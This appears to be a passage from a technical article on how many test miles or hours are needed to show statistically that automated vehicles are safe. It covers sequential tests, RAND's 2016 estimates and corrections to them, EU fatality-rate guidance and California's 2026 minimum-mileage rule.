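With a ratio of 2 and both risks at 10%, A is 9 and B is 1/9. The vehicle passes once m1τ reaches 4.39 + 1.39y, where y is the number of failures. If the test counts deaths at the rate above, the earliest pass comes after about 400 million miles, and each death adds 127 million miles to the distance required. If it counts injuries, the earliest pass comes after 5.7 million miles, and each injury adds 1.8 million.

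In the handbook's worked example, a buyer such as the Air Force or Navy receives aircraft electronics in monthly lots. Equipment that fails every 50 hours on average should be rejected, equipment that fails every 100 hours should be accepted, and both sides accept a 20% risk of a wrong decision. A lot with no failures passes after 140 hours. The first failure, at 50 hours, raises the test time needed to pass to 209 hours. Further failures at 90, 120, 250 and 390 hours raise it to 487 hours, when the lot passes. In a second version, the fourth failure comes at 150 hours instead of 250, and the lot is rejected at once because four failures within the first 173 hours are grounds for rejection.

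### How much a sequential test saves

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same two risks needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test, whether the true rate is m0 or m1. For a ratio of 2 and risks of 10%, Wald's approximations give an average m1τ of about 11.5 for a vehicle at m0, 9.1 for one at m1, and 5.1 for one ten times better than m1. The full fixed-length plan needs 18.8.

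The saving is smallest for vehicles whose true rate lies between the two rates, because their records fit both about equally well. At about 72% of m1, the average test length rises to 13.9, and a single test can run far longer. The department therefore sets a limit on its sequential tests. Its plan for a ratio of 2 and nominal risks of 10% ends at an m1τ of 20.6 or at the 16th failure, whichever comes first. The table gives parts of this plan in miles, again counting reported injuries.

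| Failures so far | Fails if this many occur within | Passes at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.7 million miles |
| 1 | – | 7.5 million miles |
| 3 | 0.9 million miles | 11.1 million miles |
| 5 | 4.5 million miles | 14.7 million miles |
| 10 | 13.5 million miles | 23.7 million miles |
| 16 | 26.8 million miles | – |

Cutting the test short makes the true risks of this plan 12.8% each, not 10%. A fixed-length plan with the same true risks would need an m1τ of about 14.8, so the sequential plan can take up to 39% longer. The department tells managers to budget for the longest possible test, and to choose a fixed length if they must know the duration in advance.

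The upper bound on a vehicle's failure rate also depends on how many failures it had when it passed. By the handbook's tables, a pass with no failures gives 90% confidence that the rate is below 52% of m1. With five failures, the bound at the same confidence is 91% of m1.

Wald's method does not pass a vehicle in fewer miles than the zero-failure test. At a consumer's risk of 10%, a vehicle can pass the zero-failure test at an m1τ of 2.3, but can pass Wald's test with a ratio of 2 only at 4.39 or later. Wald's test could match the shorter distance only by failing good vehicles 68% of the time, as the zero-failure test does. Betschinske and colleagues therefore see its main benefit as letting the developer continue the same test after a failure and keep counting the miles already driven, instead of starting a new test.

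### Bounds that hold at every look

Wald's test requires the tester to stop when the count reaches a line. A developer may prefer to keep driving past that point for other reasons, or a regulator may want to check the record whenever a question comes up. They need a bound that stays valid however often they check the record and whenever they stop.

A regulator can check the likelihood ratio L after every mile and still limit the consumer's risk. Its inverse, R = 1/L, grows with every mile without a failure. For a vehicle at m1, R behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, starting at 1 and averaging 1 however long the game lasts. The chance that R ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 10 would come out ahead on average. A regulator who passes vehicles only when R reaches 10 therefore has a consumer's risk of at most 10%, even if the test runs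 for years.

With a ratio of 2, this rule passes a vehicle when m1τ reaches 4.61 + 1.39y, slightly later than Wald's test would. The rule has no line for failing a vehicle. A vehicle with a true rate of m0 will eventually pass, at an average m1τ of 15.0, so there is no producer's risk if the developer can wait long enough. A vehicle with a true rate above about 72% of m1 may never pass.

The same method can give a range of plausible failure rates instead of testing only one. The tester repeats the calculation for every possible rate and discards those for which R has reached 10. The result is a confidence sequence, which *Universal Inference* (2019) defines as an infinite series of confidence intervals that are all valid at the same time. A 90% confidence sequence has a 10% chance of ever missing the true rate, whereas an ordinary 90% interval has that chance each time someone calculates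 it.

R still depends on the choice of m0. The tester can avoid relying on a single value by averaging R over many possible rates. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives a boundary for Poisson-like data this way, using a gamma distribution to weight the rates. The last column of the next table uses a simple case, an exponential distribution with a mean of half m1. All three columns have a consumer's risk of about 10%, but in the first column this holds only if the tester checks the results once, at a point fixed in advance.

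| Failures so far | m1τ to pass, one look | m1τ to pass, Wald's test | m1τ to pass, always-valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 21.0 |

The always-valid bound suits a developer who expects almost no failures, because a vehicle with no failures passes at 3.3, compared with 4.4 under Wald's test. Wald's test is quicker for a vehicle whose performance is closer to m0.

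These calculations assume a constant failure rate, which a fleet with regular software updates may not have. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) develops bounds for a rate that changes over time, using only the times of the events.

The military handbook has a cruder method for the same problem. Every unit from a production line goes through a short test, and the tester plots total failures against total test hours. If the plot reaches an upper line, the tester rejects the lot and stops testing until the maker has fixed the problem. A lower line limits how far a good record can offset later failures. After a long run without failures, the tester plots the next failure on the lower line, however far below it the true count lies. Seven failures in quick succession then reach the upper line, even after years of good results. A fleet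 operator could use such a chart to keep millions of good miles from masking a bad software update.

### Sequential tests on automated vehicles

Sequential methods suit self-driving cars in principle, since test miles are expensive and failures occur one at a time, but few applications have been published. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) treats road testing as a series of decisions. The developer uses the number of hazardous events so far to decide how much more to drive, aiming to reach a required level of confidence that the vehicle is safe. If many hazardous events occur early, further testing will probably never produce that confidence, and the developer is better off stopping to improve the vehicle.

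*A Method for Determining Mileage Accumulation for Robustness Validation* (Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri, 2024) is closer to the military plans. It uses Wald's test to decide how far to drive a car with driver-assistance features. Its chart plots mishaps against miles or hours and, like the handbook's, has regions for accepting, rejecting and continuing to test.

Betschinske and colleagues found a weakness in how the method sets its two failure rates. Almasri and colleagues use the acceptable failure rate as the better rate, m0, and derive the worse rate, m1, from a statistical confidence interval. Because m1 is above the acceptable limit, the test protects the public only from vehicles that exceed the limit by at least that margin. If m1 is twice m0 and both risks are 10%, a vehicle exactly at the limit would pass about 90% of the time, and one with a failure rate 44% above it would still pass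 about half the time.

This choice also makes the test shorter than a zero-failure test of the same acceptable rate, because it tests a weaker claim about the vehicle. To limit the chance that an unacceptable vehicle passes, the acceptable rate has to be m1, and the developer has to name a lower rate that the vehicle can achieve.

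## RAND's 2016 calculation of the miles needed

The best-known estimate of the test miles self-driving cars would need, by Kalra and Paddock, uses human drivers as the standard. It is based on the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show that it is no worse than human drivers, how far to measure its own failure rate, and how far to show that it is better than them.

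To convert miles into years, RAND assumed a fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any known fleet, driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. Without stopping for charging or repairs, the fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year. Google's actual fleet of 55 cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Human drivers would average one reported injury and 0.014 deaths over that distance, so Google's record could provide almost no evidence about its cars' injury or death rates.

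### Driving without a failure

Kalra and Paddock start with the probability F that a vehicle fails in any one mile. Its reliability R is 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a failure is R^n. For a confidence level C, the distance is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

If F is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and C is 95%, n is 275 million miles, which would take the imagined fleet 12.5 years to drive. When F is this small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so RAND's formula is effectively the zero-failure formula from ISO 21448 with the human death rate as m1.

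The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. That level would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while at 99% it would be 420 million.

*Driving to Safety* calls the result a lower bound because the calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. A vehicle 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles. It would complete the test without a death, and so pass, only 9% of the time, which makes the producer's risk 91%. Even a vehicle 80% safer would pass only 55% of the time.

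### Measuring the failure rate

The next calculation has no pass mark. It gives the distance needed to estimate a vehicle's failure rate to within a chosen percentage δ. If a fleet has x failures, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x failures either side of x, which is a fraction 1.96/√x of the estimate. Setting that fraction equal to δ gives the number of failures needed, and dividing by the assumed failure rate m gives the miles:

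x = (1.96 / δ)²

n = x / m

For a precision of 20%, x is 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years. Halving the margin of error requires four times the distance, so a precision of 10% requires 35 billion miles and 5% requires 141 billion.

A safer vehicle's failure rate takes more miles to measure because there are fewer failures to count. For a vehicle with half the human death rate, the same 20% precision would take 17.6 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that vehicles become harder to assess as they improve, but this applies only to measuring a vehicle's own rate. Comparing a vehicle with human drivers takes fewer miles if the vehicle is safer, because the difference is easier to detect.

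### Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers

For the comparison, the vehicle passes if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below the human rate:

(x + 1.645√x) / n < m1

The multiplier is 1.645 because only the upper bound matters. The distance also depends on how safe the vehicle really is. Kalra and Paddock assume a vehicle that is better than human drivers by a fraction A, which makes the design rate m0 = (1 − A)m1. Their formula for the distance is

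n = m0 · (1.645 / (m1 − m0))²

If A is 20%, m0 is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is 5 billion miles. At that distance, the average number of deaths for such a vehicle lies right on the pass mark, so it has only about a 50% chance of passing. To raise the chance to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add a second term:

n = m0 · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (m1 − m0))²

This gives 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years of driving. The table has RAND's results for all three kinds of failure. The injury and crash figures in the third row come from the same formula.

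| Purpose of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement, with a 50% chance of passing | 5 billion (225 years) | 70 million (3.2 years) | 28 million (1.3 years) |
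| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A journal published a revised version in September 2016 with the same formulas and results. In it, Kalra and Paddock add that the test miles must match the mix of conditions in which people drive. If 10% of human miles are in snow, 10% of test miles must be too. They also warn that developers will improve their vehicles during a years-long test, and that the changed vehicles may need more miles. Both versions disclose that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and state that neither the spouse nor Google influenced the work.

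### Checking the third calculation

The 11.3 billion miles are slightly too few. A count of failures varies by chance, and the size of that variation depends on the true rate. Kalra and Paddock use the variation for a vehicle at m0 throughout. But the consumer's risk concerns a vehicle at m1, which has more deaths on average and therefore more variation. Using the right variation for each vehicle gives

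n = ((1.645√m1 + 0.842√m0) / (m1 − m0))²

For a 20% improvement, this is 13.2 billion miles. The exact Poisson formula gives 12.9 billion, with about 120 deaths allowed.

The effect on the two risks is modest. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the safer vehicle 99. Under RAND's rule, a vehicle passes with up to 106 deaths. The rule's true consumer's risk is 5.9% instead of 5%, and its producer's risk is 22% instead of 20%.

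The error is much larger for vehicles that are much safer than human drivers. RAND's formula uses a normal approximation, which treats the number of failures as following a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock limit this approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. In a test that counts deaths and that the vehicle has an 80% chance of passing, more than 30 deaths are expected only if the vehicle's death rate is less than about 31% below that of human drivers, but their graph extends the curve to much larger improvements.

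For an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a vehicle that never kills anyone needs 275 million miles to pass at the same confidence. The exact plan takes 580 million miles and allows two deaths. The table compares the formula with exact plans that have a consumer's risk of 5% and give the safer vehicle at least an 80% chance of passing.

| Improvement over human drivers | Miles by RAND's formula | Miles by an exact plan | Deaths allowed | Safer vehicle passes |
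|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 222 billion | about 2,340 | 80% |
| 10% | 51 billion | 54 billion | about 550 | 80% |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | about 120 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 177 million | 580 million | 2 | 87% |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 92% |

The size of the improvement affects the miles needed far more than the choice of formula does. A vehicle 5% safer than human drivers needs about 380 times as many miles as one 80% safer. Kalra and Paddock call the 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement "almost ludicrous", because the fleet they assume would take nearly 10,000 years to drive them.

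The 11 billion miles therefore apply to a vehicle that is only modestly safer than human drivers. A developer who expects the vehicle to prevent four deaths in five needs about 580 million miles, a twentieth of that distance. But the developer has to choose the plan before knowing how safe the vehicle is. If the vehicle turns out to be only 20% safer, it will average five deaths over the 580 million miles and have a 12% chance of passing.

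Kalra and Paddock also state that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically demonstrate any improvement between 5% and 90% if the test counts deaths. By their formula, the fleet would need only about three years to demonstrate a 90% improvement. The exact plan takes 20 years, so correcting the formula strengthens their conclusion.

### What follows for testing before release

Kalra and Paddock conclude from these figures that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". A test fleet would take decades or centuries to provide the evidence, and developers want to sell their vehicles long before then. Kalra and Paddock recommend other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests, but doubt that even these can establish safety before release. They therefore want regulators to plan for uncertainty through pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability,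 and through rules that change as evidence comes in.

The conclusion concerns only what test driving before release can show, by itself, about deaths and injuries. A short test can't show whether a vehicle is as deadly as human drivers or safer, so the conclusion does not imply that the vehicles are dangerous. Test driving is still useful, since by Kalra and Paddock's figures a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle injures people no more often than human drivers do.

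Although 11.3 billion miles is too far for a small fleet to drive, a widely sold vehicle could cover the distance in a few years, so its safety could eventually be measured. All US drivers together cover that distance in about 30 hours at 2024 traffic levels.

But a test that long would expose the public to much the same danger as releasing the vehicle. About 124 people would die during the 11.3 billion miles if the vehicle were as safe as human drivers, and about 99 if it were 20% safer. Developers usually reduce the danger by putting a trained operator behind the wheel. The test then measures the vehicle and the operator together, so the developer has to work out what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

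### Earlier arguments from aviation and German motorways

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

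Their paper includes a plan with both risks, in which a good system fails once every 10 billion hours and a bad one fails ten times as often. The test ends at the third failure, and the system passes if that failure comes late enough. This is equivalent to a fixed plan that covers 8.2 billion hours and allows two failures, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 1.2%. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 342 years, the average wait for a good system's third failure. The testers could stop after 93 years if there had been no more than two failures, because the copies would have run for 8.2 billion hours and the system would already have passed.

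RAND's benchmark, the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Butler and Finelli's target for aircraft software is about 2,700 times lower, so a large fleet of cars could eventually complete RAND's test, but no realistic number of aircraft could complete Butler and Finelli's.

They also examined a shortcut, in which developers fix each fault as it appears and use the trend in failures to predict the reliability of the final version. In one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the software was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report the same pattern on a smaller scale in a military-style command and control system, where almost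 12 times as much testing increased the time between failures less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a perfect record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After a time t0 without a failure, the probability that the system will run for a further time t without one is

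t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, this probability is one half, so a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death would have an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without one. A shorter test can support such a claim only if the observer had strong reasons to believe it beforehand. Later Bayesian replies to RAND are mainly about how much earlier evidence can reduce the miles needed.

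*How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winner, 2015) set up the same kind of Poisson calculation in Germany a few months before the RAND report. Winner and a colleague, Wachenfeld, estimated that a self-driving car for German motorways would need 6.62 billion kilometers (4.1 billion miles) of test driving, ten times the average distance between fatal crashes on those roads. The exact formula gives a similar multiple for a vehicle twice as safe as human drivers. With a consumer's risk of 5% and four fatal crashes allowed, such a vehicle would pass a test of 9.2 times the average distance about half the time.

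The distance in the German example is close to RAND's 5 billion miles, although the vehicle in that example is much safer than human drivers. Fatal crashes on German motorways are so rare that it takes billions of miles to show even a large improvement.

### Larger fleets and more frequent failures

The assumed fleet of 100 cars is the easiest part of the calculation to dispute. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts the 8.8 billion miles but calls the 400 years "just silly". If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Tesla alone has sold more than a million cars a year for some time, though Jones does not know how many miles those cars drive autonomously.

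The objection is right that a larger fleet would finish the test in fewer years, but the fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles. The test would also no longer come before release, since 100,000 cars driven an hour a day are cars in ordinary use. Waymo's fleet has now driven 271 million miles without a driver, nearly the distance of RAND's shortest test for deaths, but it did so while carrying the public.

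Jones was replying to Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper, who had defended RAND's reasoning. Strigini accepts that its assumptions are normally wrong, because the vehicle and its use both change. But he argues that the calculation describes the best case, in which every mile counts as evidence. If a developer's claim fails even in that case, it is certainly too optimistic.

Jones also argues that another driver will be at fault in many of the deaths. If other drivers cause half of all deaths and a self-driving car can't avoid any of those, even a car that never causes a death would have half the human death rate, and showing this would take about 1.8 billion miles. A benchmark of all deaths can therefore make an excellent vehicle look only moderately good. Counting only deaths that the vehicle caused would avoid this, but someone would have to decide who was at fault in each crash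 and do the same for human drivers' crashes.

A developer can also shorten the test by counting injuries instead of deaths. For a vehicle that is 80% safer by that measure, the exact plan needs 8.2 million miles, which RAND's 100 cars would cover in under five months. Kalra and Paddock accept that such tests are more feasible but consider the distances impractical for improvements below about 25%.

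This approach is weak because an injury rate doesn't determine a death rate. Human drivers injure about 71 people for every person they kill. If a self-driving car halved the number of injuries but each was twice as likely to be fatal, it would kill as many people as human drivers do and still pass a test that counts injuries. Underreporting also makes the human injury rate less certain. An estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite would raise the rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles.

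### A human benchmark that changes

RAND calculated all of its distances as if the human failure rate were known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that it is neither, and that allowing for this would require more miles. One reason they give is that a single year's deaths provide only an estimate of the underlying rate. This hardly matters for the whole country, where chance alone would typically change the 2013 total of 32,719 deaths by about 0.6%. It matters much more for a small area such as Rhode Island, where chance could easily change the estimated 2025 total of 37 deaths by 16%.

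Real changes in the rate are a bigger problem. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, or about 2.4% a year. At that pace, human drivers would take about nine years to match a vehicle that started out 20% safer, and RAND's fleet would need much longer than that to finish its test.

The rate has risen and fallen since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) lists 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles for 2014, a peak of 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 for 2025. An autonomous vehicle with a rate of 1.2 would have been safer than human drivers in 2021 but more dangerous in 2025.

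The latest rate is lower again. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, puts it at 1.02 for the first half of the year, compared with 1.05 for the first half of 2025. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so the figure for all of 2026 will probably be higher. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, gives a higher rate of 1.12 for the same six months.

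The death rate also depends on whether it includes motorcyclists. They account for 0.7% of the miles driven but 16% of the deaths, according to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP. Leaving them out would lower the 2025 rate from 1.10 to about 0.94. Kalra and Paddock include motorcyclists because self-driving cars might one day replace all kinds of vehicle, and some motorcyclists might switch to them. The lower rate seems the fairer comparison for a robotaxi that replaces car trips today.

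The table shows how these choices change the distance for a test without any deaths, at 95% confidence.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| US, 2013 (RAND's figure) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, 2025, without motorcyclists | 0.94 | 320 million |
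| US, first half of 2026 (NHTSA) | 1.02 | 294 million |
| US, first half of 2026 (NSC) | 1.12 | 267 million |
| Arizona, 2025 | 1.50 | 200 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |

The national fatality rate has changed so little since 2013 that RAND's figure of 275 million miles is still about right. The rate varies much more from state to state. A vehicle tested in Massachusetts against the national rate could pass while being almost twice as deadly as the state's human drivers.

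### Accepting a vehicle that may be slightly worse

A regulator could also accept a vehicle without proof that it is safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock suggest a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The regulator would accept a vehicle if the test showed that it was not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. Kalra and Paddock do not calculate how many miles this would save.

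With a margin of 10%, the requirement rate m1 is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. For a vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers, a plan with a consumer's risk of 5% and an 80% chance of passing requires 6.1 billion miles, less than half the 12.9 billion needed to prove that the vehicle is safer.

The saving in miles depends on the vehicle being safer than the regulator requires. If it is only as safe as human drivers, showing that it is no more than 10% worse takes about 60 billion miles. The shorter test, of 6.1 billion miles, is also more lenient. A vehicle as safe as human drivers passes it 19% of the time, and one that is 10% worse passes 5% of the time. A regulator who chooses such a plan has to justify allowing some vehicles that kill more people than human drivers do, in return for getting safer ones on the road sooner.

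## The EU's fatality target and California's minimum test miles

A test needs both a target failure rate and a set length. The EU's current rules for driverless vehicles suggest a target death rate but no test length, and California's require a minimum number of test miles without setting a failure rate.

### The EU's death rate

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* lists what a manufacturer must show before an authority approves a driverless vehicle's automated driving system. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. In setting them, it must consider any available information on crashes, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology.

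A footnote to this duty gives an example of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

The figure is not binding. The footnote describes it as "indicative" and allows the manufacturer to use any other measure that demonstrates an absence of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must demonstrate this absence both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly adds rules for valet parking, leaves the footnote unchanged.

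The rate is per hour, so how strict it is per mile depends on speed. The table converts it for three average speeds. For comparison, the US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Average speed | Deaths per 100 million miles at the EU rate | Death-free miles needed at 5% consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.0 | 300 million |
| 25 mph | 0.4 | 750 million |
| 60 mph | 0.17 | 1.8 billion |

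A slow shuttle could therefore meet the EU rate while causing about as many deaths per mile as US drivers do. To meet the same rate, a truck on a motorway would have to cause only about one-sixth as many deaths per mile as the shuttle.

### The test that the EU rate would need

If the requirement rate m1 is 10^-7 deaths per hour, the zero-failure formula gives a test of 3.0 / 10^-7, or 30 million hours. At RAND's average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, which would take RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars 34 years to drive.

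A larger fleet would finish sooner, but EU rules limit its growth. A manufacturer can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year, though the Commission is lifting this limit for valet parking. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to complete the 30 million hours.

As with any zero-failure test, a vehicle twice as safe as required would fail 78% of the time. A plan that holds both risks at 5% for such a vehicle would take 314 million hours and allow 22 deaths. The same 1,500 vehicles would need 57 years to complete it.

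The regulation does not require either test. Its performance requirements and list of tests specify no total distance or confidence level. The list has thirteen kinds of test, such as changing lanes and avoiding a pedestrian, and sets a minimum duration only for lane keeping, which is five minutes. The manufacturer must report the uncertainty in its validation results, but the regulation sets no limit on it.

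The manufacturer supplies most of the evidence. It submits a hazard analysis and its validation plans and results. Validation can include simulation, laboratory tests of hardware and driving on public roads, but simulation can't replace the listed physical tests. The authority makes spot checks and must run or witness some tests itself. It decides how many, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, an addendum on testing by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025).

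### Why the EU leaves the criterion to manufacturers

The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already published guidance on the criterion in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024). In it, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues call the footnote "merely one example" and give several reasons for not treating it as a general limit. The rate is an average over the whole transport system, so it may not suit any particular vehicle or place. They would compare a robotaxi with taxis, a driverless shuttle with buses, and a vehicle that carries goods between hubs with trucks. But detailed data on such services may not exist, and countries differ in how they record crashes and how many they miss.

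Crash data also don't separate careful and competent drivers from everyone else. Drivers in fatal crashes are an especially poor guide to how a careful driver performs, so the guidance suggests that manufacturers could set themselves a stricter limit. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, using them as the benchmark would double the test miles needed.

The UK has the same difficulty. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard in words, requiring safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A tester would have to estimate those drivers' failure rate before calculating a test distance.

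The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft EU regulation let manufacturers set the acceptable level of safety for their own vehicles. It wanted authorities to set that level. It also considered the draft's provisions for testing in real traffic insufficient.

The objection is strong because a manufacturer gains from a lenient criterion. The authority can reject a weak justification, but it has no number in the regulation to cite. A fixed death rate would solve only part of the problem. Without a required confidence level, one manufacturer could offer 7 million hours without a death, which gives 50% confidence that its vehicles meet the EU rate, while another drove 46 million to reach 99%. Authorities would need to fix both the death rate and the confidence level to make the two approvals comparable.

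### Evidence without 30 million hours

The 2024 guidance describes three ways to estimate the remaining risk. The manufacturer can simulate many scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs on the road. It can replay recorded trips with the current software to estimate how many crashes would have happened. Or it can break a rare failure down into more frequent ones and test for those on the road.

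The third method can greatly shorten a test. Suppose a death requires two independent faults in the same hour. If each fault occurs in one hour out of 3,200, both occur in about one hour out of 10 million, which matches the EU rate. To demonstrate each fault's rate at a consumer's risk of 5%, the manufacturer needs about 9,500 hours of driving without that fault, and the same hours can count toward both tests.

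The reduction in test hours depends on the faults being independent. If fog blinds the camera and the laser scanner at the same time, the two faults could coincide as often as once in 3,200 hours, and 9,500 hours of driving could not rule out joint faults much rarer than that. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore require the manufacturer to use the system's design to show that the faults are independent.

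After approval, manufacturers must notify authorities of serious crashes without delay and report every year on whether the system performs as well as it did in the assessment. Under the guidance, the yearly report should include total distance and operating time, which a tester needs to calculate a failure rate.

But counting deaths alone would be a slow way to detect a bad system. In one year, 1,500 vehicles operating ten hours a day would drive for 5.5 million hours. A system with three times the EU rate of deaths would cause 1.6 deaths on average in that time, with a 19% chance of causing none.

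### California's minimum mileage

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed its mileage rule in April 2025, revised the wider package twice after public comment, and adopted it on April 28, 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy vehicles commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, the same distances as in the original proposal.

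The compulsory phases and the minimum test miles are both new. Previously, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*, a manufacturer could apply for a deployment permit without ever having held a testing permit. Heavy vehicles could not get a permit at all. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this had effectively barred driverless trucks from California while states such as Texas let the technology advance.

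A truck manufacturer now needs a million test miles before deployment in California, half of them driverless. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that up to 400,000 of these can come from other jurisdictions. Under the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, miles from elsewhere count only if the driving conditions match those planned in California or are similar in key respects, including the type of road, speed, climate and signage. This condition addresses every test plan's assumption that the test resembles later use.

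The DMV presents the minimum as one of several criteria for judging whether a manufacturer is ready to move to the next phase. It says the rule for out-of-state miles is meant to ensure that they are a reliable basis for showing safe performance in California. Its announcement does not connect the distances to a crash rate or set a maximum number of crashes.

### What 50,000 miles can show

By itself, the minimum is a test plan that sets an exposure τ but no limit on failures. Any vehicle whose manufacturer completes the distance passes, so the consumer's risk is 100% and the producer's risk is zero. RAND's fleet of 100 cars could complete 50,000 miles in 20 hours.

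Suppose the DMV also required the miles to be free of crashes. At a consumer's risk of 5%, 50,000 crash-free miles would show that the crash rate is below 3.0 / 0.05 = 60 crashes per million miles. The human rate is about 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, so the test could rule out only vehicles that crash at least 18 times as often as human drivers. The table gives the same calculation for the other distances in the rule. Its last two columns use the human rate for all vehicles, but a test of trucks would need the rate for human-driven trucks.

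| Crash-free miles | Crash rate ruled out, per million miles | Chance of no crash at the human rate | Chance of no crash at ten times the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (light, one phase) | 60 | 85% | 19% |
| 100,000 (light, both phases) | 30 | 72% | 3.7% |
| 500,000 (heavy, one phase) | 6.0 | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 1 million (heavy, both phases) | 3.0 | 3.7% | under 0.1% |

Even these figures make the rule look more effective than it is, because a safety driver sits in the vehicle for the first half of the miles and can prevent crashes. The distances also provide almost no evidence about deaths, since a light vehicle 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

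The 50,000-mile minimum is more useful for detecting frequent problems. A system that breaks down every 5,000 miles will average ten breakdowns in 50,000 miles, and will almost certainly have at least one. The DMV collects data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, any of which could be frequent enough to show up. Under the new rules, reports of system failures replace disengagement reports. The DMV agreed with manufacturers that disengagement reports included too many routine events.

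### The safety case in California

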